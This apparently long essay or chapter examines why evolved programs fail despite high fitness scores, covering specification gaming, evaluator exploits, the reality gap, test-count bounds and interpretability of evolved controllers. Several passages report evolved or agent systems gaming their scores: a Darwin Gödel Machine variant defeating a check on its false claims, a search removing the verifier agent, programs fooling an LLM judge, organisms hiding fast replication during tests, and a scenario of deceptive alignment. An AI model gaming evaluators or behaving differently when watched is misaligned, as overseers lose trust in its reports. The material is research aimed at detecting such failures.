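A defender of evolution can reply that the goal can be kept outside the program that evolves. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the same outside evaluator tests every variant, however many rewrites separate it from the first. The archive also keeps earlier versions, so a bad change need not affect every later variant. If the evaluator caught 95% of the harmful changes in the calculation above, the risk per rewrite would fall to 0.05%, and the chance of surviving 100 rewrites would rise to about 95%.

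That calculation assumes that the evaluator's mistakes are random, but a variant that gets a high score by deceiving the evaluator has more chances to reproduce, so the search favors changes that the evaluator misses. When a variant defeated the check on false claims, for example, the evaluator's code had not changed, but the information reaching it had. An outside evaluator therefore provides a fixed standard only if the variants cannot tamper with it or its inputs, and even then it fixes only how variants are scored, not the goal. The archive helps with recovery once somebody has noticed a problem, but it cannot reveal a problem that the scores conceal.

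The Darwin Gödel Machine is also a limited test of Yudkowsky's claim, because its language model never changed and whatever goals the agents had came largely from that model and from the researchers' instructions. The argument hardly applies to most evolved controllers. Google's scheduling rule, for example, ranks machines and does not write its own successor. AlphaEvolve comes slightly closer to improving itself, because it sped up a calculation used in training Gemini, the model that writes its variants. This cut Gemini's training time by 1%, according to Google DeepMind, but people still decide how to train each new model and whether to use it.

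A proof-based machine would also need a good specification. People would have to write its utility function, and anything they left out would still be missing after every rewrite.

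## What a fitness score fails to specify

Selection acts on a program's score, so it has no effect on anything the score does not measure. Yudkowsky (2008) wrote in a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* that evolutionary programming yields code that usually does what its user asked in the tested circumstances, but may also "do something else on the side". His concern was AI that rewrites itself, but the observation applies equally to a furnace controller.

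A program can score well and still fail in use for three main reasons. The score may omit a requirement, so a program can earn an excellent and accurate score and still be useless. The simulator or evaluator may have a flaw that makes the score inaccurate. Or the tests may miss situations that the program will encounter in use.

*Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety* (2019) applies a standard classification of machine-learning accidents to an office-cleaning robot with an evolved controller. One category covers accidents that can arise when the true objective, such as human feedback, is impractical to evaluate often. Nobody can judge millions of cleaned offices, so a designer must substitute a formula, a simulator and a limited set of tests.

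### Requirements that the score leaves out

In 1994 Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures made of jointed blocks, each with a small neural network driving its joints. He scored them by their average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. He hoped they would walk, but the search produced tall, rigid creatures that fell over, some somersaulting to travel further. The scores were accurate, because the creatures did move quickly as they fell, but the formula didn't require the speed to come from the joints. Sims fixed the problem by letting each creature settle before the measurement began.

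The case comes from *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2020), a collection of researchers' first-hand accounts. In another account, Peter Krcah bred creatures to jump and scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Some were tall towers that stood still. Krcah then scored them instead by the height reached by whichever block had started lowest. The search produced a creature with a heavy head on a long, thin pole, which toppled head first and swung its foot into the air. It scored almost ten times better than the real jumpers.

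Software tests can leave out requirements too. GenProg is a genetic programming system that evolves patches for faulty programs. When MIT's Lincoln Laboratory tried it on a broken sorting program, the tests checked only that the output was in order. GenProg's patch made the program return an empty list, which passed because it has no numbers out of order. A complete test would also have required the output to contain the same numbers as the input. In another project, the score limited the processor time a program could use, and GenProg produced programs that slept forever.

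Experts often leave requirements out of a fitness score that their colleagues would take for granted. One evolved lens system performed twice as well as the best designs from an earlier study, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick. The actuator limits that Soltoggio found missing from the two-lag controller were a similar omission.

*Barbarians at the Gate* (2025) reports a recent example from searches with OpenEvolve, an open-source system modelled on AlphaEvolve. The task was to improve a team of language-model agents that write software together. An automatic annotator counted the team's failures, f, and the score was:

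score = 1 / (1 + f)

In one configuration, the search could change which agents the team had, and it removed the agent that verified the others' work. Removing that agent also removes any verification failures, so if a team had four failures and two of them concerned verification, its score would rise from 0.20 to 0.33. In the experiment, the team without the verifier completed 30% of the programming tasks, compared with 40% for the original team and 53% for the best evolved one.

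None of these cases shows how often the problem occurs. Lehman and colleagues asked for surprising stories and chose from 90 submissions. *Barbarians at the Gate* gives a rough breakdown of failures, based on a language model's judgement of 420 records. About a third were crashes or exhausted budgets, and roughly half were searches that stalled. The remaining sixth or so were programs that ran but had flaws such as ignored constraints, overfitting or exploits of the evaluator. Exploits are therefore a minority of failures, but they are harder to notice than crashes because they look like successes.

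The same freedom also produces useful designs. Antoine Cully and colleagues evolved a large collection of gaits for a six-legged robot, sorted by how much of the time each foot touched the ground. They expected to find no gait in which the feet never touched the ground, but the search found one in which the robot lay on its back and walked on its elbows. Like the falling tower, this gait satisfies the formula in an unexpected way, but it could help a robot with damaged feet. Whether such a result is a loophole or a discovery depends on what people want from it, which neither formula specified.

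### Flaws in the simulator or evaluator

In 1997 Robert Feldt evolved controllers to brake aircraft landing on a carrier. The aircraft's hook catches a cable, and the controller sets the pressure on two drums that hold the cable back. The score penalised high forces on the aircraft and pilot. Almost immediately, the search found controllers with nearly perfect scores, even for heavy bombers. These controllers applied so much force that the number no longer fitted in the computer's memory and rolled over to zero (in 16-bit arithmetic, for example, 65,536 becomes 0), so the simulator recorded a perfectly gentle landing.

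This is different from an omission. The score did penalise high force, but the simulator reported a false value for it.

Flaws can also arise from ordinary approximations. Sims's simulator at first used Euler's method, which assumes that speed and acceleration stay constant during each short time step h. If a body part swings back and forth at ω radians per second on a frictionless spring, each Euler step multiplies its energy by:

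1 + (h·ω)²

The true factor is 1, since the energy should stay constant. With steps of a hundredth of a second, a slow swing at 2 radians per second gains about 4% in energy over a second, which might escape notice. A fast twitch at 60 radians per second gains 36% in every step. Sims's search found swimmers that twitched small body parts quickly and used this false energy to speed through the water. The numerical method worked well for typical motion, but the search favored fast motions that it simulated badly.

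An evaluator's rare errors matter more when its scores drive selection. Suppose it gives a falsely high score to one program in 10,000. Someone testing a single design would probably never see the error, but it would occur about 2,200 times in a search as large as Keane and colleagues' run, with 21.8 million candidates. Each time, the false score would make that program more likely to reproduce.

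A flaw in the evaluator can raise the scores of programs that do not exploit it. In one GenProg experiment, the evaluator compared each program's output with correct answers stored in files. One candidate deleted the files. Because of how the evaluator handled missing files, it then gave every candidate a perfect score.

Language models have made exploits more varied, because they can write any code that the evaluator will run. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve, describes exploits as a frequent failure. One user's search had created a new type of list with its own definition of "length".

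*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* reports what it calls a "cheating phenomenon" in AlphaEvolve's mathematical experiments. One source was checking a condition at only a limited number of points when it has to hold everywhere. Suppose a function must never be negative, and the evaluator checks it at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on. The function cos(20πx) passes every check because it equals 1 at each of these points, but it falls to −1 halfway between them. A finer grid would catch this function, but a cosine with a higher frequency could still pass. To rule out such failures, the evaluator needs a proof that the function stays nonnegative between the points, for example one based on a limit on how steep it can be.

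*LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (2026) audited five evaluators and found that three of them accepted programs that skipped most of the task. In the worst run on a database scheduling problem, the 69 highest-ranked distinct programs all used the same exploit. In another task, programs had to plan cheap routes for copying data between cloud regions. The evaluator took prices from data the program submitted with its plan instead of from the actual network, so a plan could appear to cost a fraction of its true price. Rerunning the evaluator gave the same false price, and only a comparison with the real network revealed the error.

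Some of these flaws can be repaired with one line of code. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) evolved programs that choose which stored data a language model keeps when its memory is limited. The evaluator did not check that a program stayed within its budget of items, and the search produced programs that exceeded it. The researchers added the check, corrected the affected programs and tested them again. But another exploit of an unenforced rule appeared at step 1,264 of a longer run. They rejected that program and instead reported one from step 1,073 that the search had discarded.

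Correcting a fitness function repeatedly does not always make it adequate. William Punch worked with physicists to find low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms. The search placed all the atoms at the same point, which the physicists' energy model allowed. They corrected the model, but the next search produced a result that violated another physical law, and they then ended the collaboration.

### The reality gap

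A simulator without bugs still differs from the real plant. The reality gap is the loss of performance when a controller evolved in simulation runs on that plant. The cart from the first section shows how selection can widen this gap. In simulation, the program −100x − 14v had an ITAE of about 0.02, a hundred times lower than that of the gentler −x − 1.4v. Suppose the real motor responds a tenth of a second late, and the simulator omits this delay.

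A delay of τ seconds makes the controller act on old measurements. For a controller of the form −ω²x − 1.4ωv, the loop is stable only if:

ω·τ < 0.74

The gentle controller has ω = 1 and tolerates delays of up to 0.74 seconds, so a delay of a tenth of a second barely affects it. The fast one, which scored better in the simulator, has ω = 10 and tolerates only 0.074 seconds. On the real cart, it would make the system swing back and forth about twice a second, with each swing about three times as large as the last, until the motor reached its limit.

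In 1995, Nick Jakobi, Phil Husbands and Inman Harvey evolved neural networks to control Khepera, a small wheeled robot. They used a simulator with no noise, with about as much noise as the real robot's sensors and motors, and with twice as much. The networks transferred best to the real robot when the simulated noise matched its own. Too much noise could also cause failures, because some networks came to depend on it.

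Jakobi later proposed a more general remedy. The designer lists the few features of the world that the behaviour should depend on, such as the positions of walls, and models them reasonably well. Everything else in the simulator changes at random from one trial to the next. A network that relies on any of these changing details does well in some trials and badly in others, so selection removes it. The listed features also vary slightly, because their models will not be exact. Jakobi used such simulators to evolve networks that worked on real robots, including one that remembered which side a light had been on and turned that way at the next junction.

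With this method, the designer does not need to find every error in the simulator, but only to decide what the controller may rely on and make the rest unreliable. Researchers who train neural networks for robots now use a similar technique called domain randomisation.

For the cart, the designer could draw a new delay between 0 and 0.2 seconds for each fitness case. The fast controller would be unstable in about 63% of them. But a controller of this form needs ω below 3.7 to be stable at every delay in the range, so its ITAE with no delay is about 0.15 at best, seven times worse than 0.02. The randomised cases also would not cover a real delay of 0.3 seconds.

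Another approach uses the real plant for the last step. Cully's six-legged robot carried a collection of gaits found in simulation. When a leg broke, the robot tried promising gaits and in under two minutes found one that worked. Evolving entirely on real hardware avoids the simulator's errors, but the result can depend on that particular hardware, as Adrian Thompson's evolved circuit depended on one chip.

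### GenProg's patches under re-examination

In 2012, GenProg's developers reported that it had fixed 55 of 105 bugs in large programs, for about $8 each. Its fitness function was the number of test cases that a patched program passed. In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (2015), Qi, Long and colleagues checked what each patch did.

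| | Patches | Bugs covered |
|---|---|---|
| Reported as repairs | 414 | 55 |
| Give the right output on GenProg's own tests | 110 | 18 |
| Correct | 5 | 2 |

The 304 patches that drop out in the second row passed because of flaws in the evaluator. For libtiff, a library for image files, 73 of the 78 test scripts checked only that the program finished without reporting an error, without checking the image. For the programming language PHP, the test script was itself written in PHP and ran on the patched version. A patch could therefore pass by breaking PHP so badly that the test script crashed, because the evaluator counted the crash as a pass.

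Another 105 patches passed the tests properly but were wrong in situations the tests did not cover. Of the 110 patches that gave the right output on the tests, 104 were equivalent to deleting a piece of code or making the program return or exit early. Qi and colleagues explain that often the only test that used a buggy feature was the one that exposed the bug, so removing the feature made the test pass. One libtiff patch deleted a faulty check for oversized numbers, which reopened a security hole that let attackers run code remotely.

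Qi and colleagues built Kali, a system that can only remove functionality, to see what the evolutionary search had contributed. Kali's patches passed the tests for 27 of the bugs and correctly fixed three, while GenProg's passed the tests for 18 and correctly fixed two.

They also reran GenProg with a repaired evaluator and new tests that exposed its incorrect patches. It produced 13 new patches, all of them wrong. After the researchers added tests for those, it produced none. In the GenProg cases in Lehman and colleagues' collection, by contrast, better scores or restrictions on the programs eventually led to real repairs. A stricter score removes false successes, but it helps the search find a correct program only if the language contains one and the score gives the search some way to approach it. Most of the 105 bugs had a single failing test, so an almost correct patch scored no better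 than the original program and selection could not favor it.

The benchmark was not entirely fair to GenProg, because 36 of the 105 "bugs" were deliberate changes that developers had made to a program's functionality. The test suites also came from projects where people wrote the code. Programmers know not to repair a feature by deleting it, so nobody had written a test to check that the feature was still there.

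Incomplete tests can also contain patterns that the designer did not intend. Kai Olav Ellefsen, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune evolved networks that were supposed to learn which objects were food and which were poison. The experiment always alternated food and poison, so the best networks ignored almost everything they sensed and alternated between eating and not eating. Presenting the objects in random order solved the problem.

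### How many tests a search requires

For a program that somebody fixed before testing, the calculation is short. If its failure rate is ε, it passes n independent tests with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−εn). Setting this equal to 5% gives:

ε = ln 20 / n

About 300 passes without a failure therefore show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 1%.

The same 300 tests are much weaker evidence about a program if a search used them to select it than if it was chosen beforehand. A program with a failure rate of 1% has a 4.9% chance of passing all 300. Among 1,000 such programs, about 49 will pass, and the search will return one of them.

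A bound for searches has to cover every program that the search could have returned. There are at most 2ᵇ programs that a code of b bits can describe. The chance that at least one with a failure rate above ε passes all n tests is at most 2ᵇ·e^(−εn). Setting this to 5% gives:

ε = (b·ln 2 + ln 20) / n

For b = 100 and ε = 1%, n is about 7,200. This depends on the number of possible programs, not the number the search tried, because an evolutionary search uses earlier test results to decide what to try next.

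| Program | Bits | Passes needed for a 1% bound |
|---|---|---|
| Any program fixed in advance | – | 300 |
| Cart controller −x − 2v, 6 nodes at 3 bits each | 18 | 1,500 |
| Example above | 100 | 7,200 |
| Keane and colleagues' winner, 70 working nodes at 5 bits each | 350 | 25,000 |
| Neural network with 800,000 weights at 32 bits each | 25.6 million | 1.8 billion |

The bits per node are estimates, and the figure for the winner leaves out its numerical constants. The designer has to choose the encoding before seeing the test results, since otherwise they could give any program a one-bit name.

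The bound gives short programs a measurable advantage, which is a reason to remove code that has no effect. It does not show that large neural networks fail, because it holds for every search, including the worst, and trained networks usually do far better on new data than it guarantees. For a small evolved program, though, a fast simulator can run enough trials to obtain the guarantee.

The formula assumes that the tests are independent draws from the conditions of use, which hand-picked fitness cases are not. More tests on the six plants that Keane and colleagues used would not have shown that the evolved formula fails on a plant with a much higher gain. Hu and colleagues scored their landing programs on five starting situations. Even if those situations had been drawn at random and the program had been fixed in advance, passing all five would rule out only failure rates above 45%.

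Hand-picked cases are still useful because a designer can include a rare, dangerous situation that random draws would probably miss. Such a test can show that a program fails, but a pass doesn't show how often the program will fail in use. Random tests are also limited when failures have to be very rare, since showing a failure rate below one in a billion would take three billion passes, even for a program fixed before testing.

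### Whether an evolved program can have its own goal

The falling creatures were tall and fell under gravity, without pursuing any goal. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (Evan Hubinger and colleagues, 2019) considers the more troubling possibility that selection could produce a program that itself pursues a goal, and that this goal could differ from the score.

"Risks from Learned Optimization" calls a program an optimiser if it searches through possible actions or plans for one that scores well on an objective represented inside the program. The paper argues that selection should favour such programs when a task involves many varied situations, because a general search procedure can be shorter than a long list of special responses. But selection only requires the internal objective to produce good scores on the tests. Suppose a program earns points for reaching the exit of a maze, and in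 every test maze the exit has a green door. A program that plans routes to green doors would score as well as one that plans routes to exits. If the green door were somewhere other than the exit, the first program would still plan its route well, but it would go to the door.

That skill distinguishes a proxy goal from a fixed habit. A program that has evolved only to turn right at every junction gets lost in a new maze, while one that plans routes to green doors will find a way around new obstacles and reach the wrong place. Hubinger and colleagues also describe an extreme case, in which a program models the selection process and scores well to protect its own goal, then pursues that goal once testing has ended.

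Some evolved programs do optimise. The best procedure from Real and colleagues' AutoML-Zero adjusted a model's weights to reduce its error on training examples, while the outer search scored it on examples it had not trained on. The training error was therefore a proxy for the score. In the mathematical experiments with AlphaEvolve, the standard method was to evolve programs that search for mathematical objects. Each program had a time limit, such as 100 seconds, and was scored on the quality of the best object it found. Here the researchers had asked for optimisers and stated what they should look for. In both cases the programs searched over weights or mathematical objects, not over plans for acting in the world.

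Lehman and colleagues include a case that resembles deception. Charles Ofria was studying digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves, and wanted to stop them from evolving to replicate faster. The system tested each mutant in a separate environment and deleted any that replicated faster than its parent. Replication rates still began to rise, because the test environment always supplied the same inputs and the organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received them. A simple response to particular inputs explains this behavior, although a program hiding its abilities would do the same. The account gives no evidence that the organisms represented a goal.

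The best-known experiments on proxy goals used neural networks trained by reinforcement learning. In one from 2022, an agent learned to play a game in which a coin always lay at the right end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level. The result shows that a system can competently pursue the wrong thing, but it doesn't show that the system plans internally.

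There is no clear evidence that any of the evolved controllers described so far runs an internal search in pursuit of a proxy goal. For most of them the idea hardly makes sense, because a formula such as −x − 2v compares no alternatives, and a language with no loops and no model of the plant leaves very little room for planning. The hypothesis is more relevant to evolved agents built around a language model, which can plan. But when a variant of the Darwin Gödel Machine defeated the check on its false claims, the available evidence did not show whether it had a goal of its own or was the product of ordinary selection for a high score.

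### What the common remedies can do

Held-out tests, which play no part in the search, are the easiest way to guard against situations that the fitness cases miss. If the search returns one program and the designer then runs 300 fresh tests, the calculation for a program fixed in advance applies again, however many candidates the search tried. 530 fresh tests are enough to cover ten finalists. The advantage disappears if the designer changes the program after a failure and reuses the same tests, because those tests are then part of the search.

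Held-out tests don't reveal a missing requirement or a flawed evaluator if they use the same score. New starting positions would not have exposed the problem with Sims's falling creatures, and new cloud networks would not have exposed the false prices. Finding such problems requires measuring the result in a different way.

Random variation helps against exploits that depend on precise details, as it did with the alternating food and poison, but it wasn't enough to stop Ofria's organisms. He made the test environment's inputs as random as those in the main environment. The organisms then evolved to sometimes skip the tasks that sped up their replication. One that performed a task half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test, and could replicate faster afterwards. Ofria finally solved the problem by directly measuring what he cared about, replication rates in the main population, instead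 of relying on the separate test. He removed any organism that replicated faster than its ancestors.

The natural remedy for omissions is to add objectives, and *Barbarians at the Gate* recommends combining measures of correctness, efficiency and robustness with tests designed to break the program. This makes exploits harder because a program has to satisfy every measure at once. But the designer still has to think of each measure, and most systems then add them into a single number. In one of the paper's experiments, on spreading work evenly across processors, the researchers struggled to decide how to weigh an even load against a fast algorithm. A search can also trade one objective for another, as when Keane and colleagues' run gave up some noise reduction on one plant. If a requirement must always hold, it is safer to give no score to programs that violate it.

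Human review has caught many of the failures above. Feldt became suspicious because nearly perfect controllers had appeared too soon. In a geophysics project, evolved models of underground rock layers had excellent scores, but an expert saw at once that they were absurd. Reviewers like these apply requirements that nobody wrote down. They need to understand what they are looking at, though, and review is slow. A person might look through 69 top-ranked programs, but not 21.8 million candidates.

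Researchers have therefore used language models for part of the reviewing. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* describes an assistant that examined an experiment's design before the run and found common loopholes, although exploits still often emerged later. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) describes Vesper, a system in which a separate agent reads the code of each candidate that passes evaluation. If the agent judges that the code exploits the evaluator, the candidate cannot become a parent, which stops a recognised exploit from spreading through the population.

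The timing of such a review affects how far people can trust it. A reviewer who sees only the final program provides an independent check, but if the reviewer's verdicts decide which programs breed, they become part of the fitness function, and the search will favour any exploit the reviewer overlooks. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes an evolutionary search that used a language model as its judge and came to favour inputs that made the judge give wrong verdicts.

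## Reading and explaining an evolved program

People can review a program only if they can read it, and several writers on AI safety have doubted that people can understand evolved programs at all. Some researchers who evolve controllers for industry claim instead that genetic programming is a good way to get a learned controller people can read. The two groups are mostly discussing different programs.

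### The argument for opacity

Luke Muehlhauser, then director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), set out the sceptical view in MIRI's 2013 *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems*. Testing gives some confidence in any system, but people can check it more thoroughly if they can also inspect how it works. He quotes Blay Whitby, who wrote in 1996 that software using neural nets or genetic algorithms seems inscrutable almost by definition. People can test it on a number of cases and know that it works, but typically they will never know exactly how.

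In genetic programming, the designer specifies what counts as a high score but not how to reach it. According to Melanie Mitchell's textbook on genetic algorithms, which Muehlhauser also quotes, the resulting programs are often very long, with many irrelevant parts attached to the core that performs the task. Finding that core by hand is usually laborious and sometimes almost impossible.

In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom and Yudkowsky (2011) describe how this could affect the people a program judges. In their example, a bank's algorithm rejects black mortgage applicants although it never receives their race. If the algorithm is a decision tree, an auditor may find that it uses addresses in poor areas. If it is a complicated neural network or the product of directed evolution, they argue, it may be nearly impossible to find out why it rejects those applicants, or even how.

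A program found by directed evolution can still have the form of a decision tree. Zhou, Bacardit and colleagues (2024), in *Evolutionary Computation and Explainable AI*, cite several projects that use genetic programming to produce decision trees, and an evolved tree with five branches is as easy to read as a handmade one. Transparency also depends on size. Muehlhauser suggests that a logical system with 200 rules might be more transparent than a probabilistic network with 200 nodes, but doubts that the comparison would hold with 100,000 of each. He adds that some of a system's transparency may depend on the software used to inspect it.

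Still, a programmer can usually explain why they wrote a line, whereas a line in an evolved program may be there only because it did no harm.

### Code that does nothing

An intron is a piece of an evolved program that has no effect on its output. The cart controller −x − 2v might reappear later in a run as:

u = −x − 2·v + (v − v)·(x·x + 3·v)

The new term is always zero, so the cart moves exactly as before, but the tree has grown from 6 nodes to 18.

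The useless term can still help the program's descendants. In the 6-node program, almost any crossover changes the force. In the longer program, 7 of the 18 nodes are inside x·x + 3·v, which is multiplied by zero, so replacing any of them leaves the force unchanged. If crossover picks every node equally often, about 39% of the offspring behave exactly like the parent. Most changes to a good program are harmful, so a program with many unchanged offspring tends to have more high-scoring descendants.

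This protection is one of the main explanations of bloat, the growth in program size without a matching gain in fitness. Another is removal bias. A crossover inside the 7-node intron can remove at most 7 nodes, but the piece it inserts can be any size, so harmless changes tend to add more code than they remove. A simpler explanation is that many more long programs than short ones produce any given behaviour, so a search that has stopped improving drifts towards the long ones. According to the crossover-bias theory, repeated crossover produces many tiny programs, which are usually too small to score well, so selection removes them and the average size rises.

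Poli and Nicholas McPhee derived an equation for the growth that holds whichever explanation is correct. In standard subtree crossover, the nodes that one offspring gains are the ones the other loses, so crossover does not change the expected average size. Only selection does. Suppose fitness is positive, higher is better, and each program's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to its fitness f. If s is program size, the expected size of a parent is Σsf / Σf. Subtracting the current mean size gives:

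expected change in mean size = Cov(s, f) / mean fitness

The covariance of program size s and fitness f, Cov(s, f), is the average of (s − mean size)·(f − mean fitness). It is positive when larger programs tend to score better.

| Program | Size | Fitness | Chance of selection | Chance with size penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 2 | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| B | 7 | 4 | 25% | 36% |
| C | 9 | 4 | 25% | 29% |
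| D | 19 | 6 | 37.5% | 22% |

In this invented population, the mean size is 10, the mean fitness is 4 and the covariance is 7, so the next generation should average 10 + 7/4 = 11.75 nodes. The equation does not explain why the larger programs score better. D's extra nodes may contribute to its score, or D may have a good six-node core and 13 introns that protect it.

### Penalties, simplification and their limits

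The last column of the table shows the effect of a size penalty. If the designer subtracts c points per node, the covariance becomes Cov(s, f) − c·Var(s), where Var(s) is the variance of the sizes. Here the variance is 29, so c = 7/29, or about 0.24, stops the expected growth. But this penalty also cuts the best program's chance of selection from 37.5% to 22%, below the 25% it would have if parents were drawn at random. The penalty is the same whether D's extra nodes are introns or the reason for its high score.

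Many systems keep the best program of each size, so the designer doesn't have to choose a penalty for size. The designer can then see how much each increase in size improves performance.

Algebraic simplification removes useless code. In the 18-node controller, software can replace v − v with 0, then 0 times anything with 0, and then drop the addition of 0, which leaves the original 6 nodes. Some introns are easier to remove, such as the uncalled subroutines in Keane and colleagues' industrial controller.

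Simplifying an evolved program can change its behaviour if the language defines an operation differently from ordinary algebra. For example, ordinary algebra reduces the controller −x − 2·((x·v)/x) to −x − 2v. But if the language uses protected division, which returns 1 when the divisor is 0, the two differ when the cart is at rest exactly on the target (x = v = 0). The simplified controller outputs 0, while the original outputs −2 and pushes the cart away. An engineer who installs the original therefore can't rely on an analysis of the simplified formula.

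Simplification rules also miss a lot of dead code. Removing a branch that runs only when |x| < −1 requires a rule about absolute values, and for programs with loops no algorithm can find every piece of dead code. Testing can find more candidates for removal, but it can also make useful code look dead. Suppose a branch runs only when x > 50 and the cart never went beyond 10 in the tests. Deleting the branch leaves every score unchanged, but on a longer track the branch might bring the cart back or make it crash. A person therefore needs to read any code that never ran in the tests before deciding whether to keep it.

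Even a program with no useless code may be hard to understand, because all of its parts may affect one another. *Minimizing the EXA-GP Graph-Based Genetic Programming Algorithm for Interpretable Time Series Forecasting* (Murphy and Desell, 2024) addresses this by simplifying the search itself. The simplified algorithm produced considerably more readable forecasting programs and had the best forecasts on four of six benchmarks. Reducing complexity therefore doesn't always reduce performance, although forecasting programs, unlike controllers, have no feedback loop to destabilise.

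### The chip that detected tones

The best-known evolved design that nobody could fully explain is an electronic circuit. Thompson (1997), in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, evolved a circuit on a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose wiring the user sets by loading a string of bits. The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by holding its output high for one and low for the other. It could use a 10 × 10 block of cells in one corner of the chip, described by 1,800 bits, and had no clock or external components. The task was hard because a cell switches in billionths of a second, while even the faster tone takes a ten-thousandth of a second per cycle.

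The computer loaded each candidate into the real chip, applied bursts of both tones, and scored the candidate by the difference in its average output voltage between them. After about 3,500 generations, the circuit worked almost perfectly.

Thompson then held cells at constant values to see which ones mattered. About two-thirds made no difference. Of the rest, several had no connected path to the output, yet the circuit performed worse when Thompson held them constant. They must have influenced the circuit physically, perhaps through the shared power supply or electromagnetic coupling between neighbouring wires. Elektor's *Circuit Shorts* (2021) describes these cells as the remarkable feature of the design, because an engineer looking at the wiring would have removed them.

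The circuit also worked only over a range of about 10 °C, roughly what it had experienced during evolution. When Thompson loaded the same bit string into another part of the chip, the circuit performed worse until further evolution adapted it. Its behavior depended on the physical properties of one small patch of silicon as well as on the bit string.

Thompson and Paul Layzell later worked out much of what the circuit did. It responds to the length of each pulse, which is 500 microseconds for the slow tone and 50 for the fast one, and its output reflects that length within 200 nanoseconds of the pulse's end. But they detected no activity in the circuit during the pulse, so they could not identify what stored its length. They could still establish which parts mattered, which feature of the input the circuit used and when it failed. They also suggested that engineers could use circuits like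 this in critical applications if a simpler mechanism, perhaps one with a formal proof, could detect a failure and reset the circuit to a safe state.

A program tree differs from Thompson's circuit because its language defines the result of every operation. Arithmetic with no path to the output cannot affect it. The circuit is therefore weak evidence that evolved formulas contain hidden mechanisms. It is more relevant to programs that can affect their surroundings other than through their output, such as the GenProg candidate that deleted the files of correct answers. It also applies to any controller evolved on a physical plant, where the search can come to rely on one motor's friction or one sensor's bias. Thompson later reduced this problem for circuits by evolving them on several chips at different temperatures.

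### Short formulas as policies

*Interpretable Policies for Reinforcement Learning by Genetic Programming* (Hein, Udluft and Runkler, 2017), written by engineers at Siemens, makes one of the most detailed cases that evolved controllers can be readable. The method is meant for plants such as gas and wind turbines, where trying out bad controllers would be dangerous. A neural network first learns from recorded data to predict how the plant responds. Genetic programming then evolves formulas that perform well according to the network's predictions, so the plant never runs an untested candidate.

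The researchers measured a formula's complexity by adding up the weights of its parts. A variable, constant, addition, subtraction or multiplication counts as 1, a division as 2, a logical operation, absolute value or tanh (a smooth limiter) as 4, and an if-statement as 5. The cart controller (−1)·x − 2·v has two constants, two variables and three operations, so its complexity is 7. Each run returned the best formula at every level of complexity, so an expert can choose how much complexity to accept. During the run, the software simplified some of the best formulas, for example by replacing the sum of two constants with one constant.

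They tested the method on three simulated tasks. In mountain car, an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. In cart-pole, a cart has to keep a pole upright. The industrial benchmark imitates a machine with delayed effects and random noise, and the policy has to limit both fatigue and energy consumption. The table compares the penalties of neural policies and evolved formulas on the learned model of each task, where lower is better.

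| Task | Complexity of neural policy | Penalty of neural policy | Evolved formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car | 1,581 | 41.0 | Median 41.8 from complexity 5 |
| Cart-pole | 2,471 | 27.1 | Median 27.5 or lower from complexity 13 |
| Industrial benchmark | 43,617 | 165.5 | Median worse, one of ten runs slightly better |

The order changed on the true simulators, which the learned models had only approximated. Evolved formulas with a complexity of 11 or more outperformed the neural policy in both cart-pole and the industrial benchmark. Hein and colleagues conclude that the neural policy had exploited errors in the learned model, while the short formulas were too constrained to do so. This is good evidence that a readable controller can sometimes perform better because it is simple. But the study tested only one neural policy per task, and a network with stronger safeguards against overfitting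 might have done better.

The ten cart-pole runs also produced very similar formulas. The formulas used the same variables in nearly the same ratios, and often differed only in a factor that multiplied the whole formula. An expert can therefore look for the idea they share instead of interpreting each one separately. But all ten runs used the same learned model, so the formulas could also share a mistake from that model.

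Hein and colleagues also tried to get a readable policy by evolving formulas to imitate the neural policy's actions. This worked almost as well on mountain car but failed completely on the industrial benchmark. One reason imitation can fail is that a small error in one action changes the next measurement, so errors can build up. Imitation is a common way of explaining neural policies, and Saulières counts 34 papers that fit a readable stand-in to an opaque policy. Such a stand-in can copy individual actions closely and still be a poor guide to what the network does over time.

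The method has also worked outside simulation. *Interpretable Control by Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes an equation for balancing a physical cart-pole, learned only from recordings of people trying to balance it. The first equation the researchers tried succeeded.

### Robots and arcade games

Nadizar, Medvet and Wilson (2024), in *Naturally Interpretable Control Policies via Graph-based Genetic Programming*, moved to the harder task of controlling eight simulated robots from the widely used MuJoCo suite. They evolved policies both as Cartesian programs and as lists of instructions. The policies were competitive with leading reinforcement learning methods, and the search tended to produce small graphs even when their performance matched those methods. The researchers explained the policies by examining the graphs.

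Small graphs can still be unreliable. In *Searching for a Diversity of Interpretable Graph Control Policies*, Nadizar and Wilson (2024) note that the search often gets stuck on mediocre solutions and that the solutions it finds can be fragile. To remedy this, they keep a varied collection of good policies, as MAP-Elites does.

Adding structure does not always help. On the MuJoCo tasks, an evolved agent called MAPLE generally outperformed continuous tangled program graphs. According to *Multi-action Tangled Program Graphs for Multi-task Reinforcement Learning with Continuous Control*, MAPLE also matched the newer multi-action graphs while using a smaller model. The multi-action graphs are meant for learning several tasks at once, which these benchmarks do not test.

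More recently, Berghegger, De La Torre and colleagues evolved programs that play three Atari games from images (*Analyzing Interpretable Visual Control Policy Search and Synthesis*, 2026). They entered the work in a competition for human-competitive results. To make the programs less fragile, they scored each one under several conditions.

| Game | Average human | Evolved, average | Evolved, best | Reinforcement learning, best |
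|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 14.6 | 19.5 | 21 | 21 |
| Freeway | 29.6 | 26.1 | 28 | 34 |
| Bowling | 160.7 | 172.2 | 223 | Over 200 |

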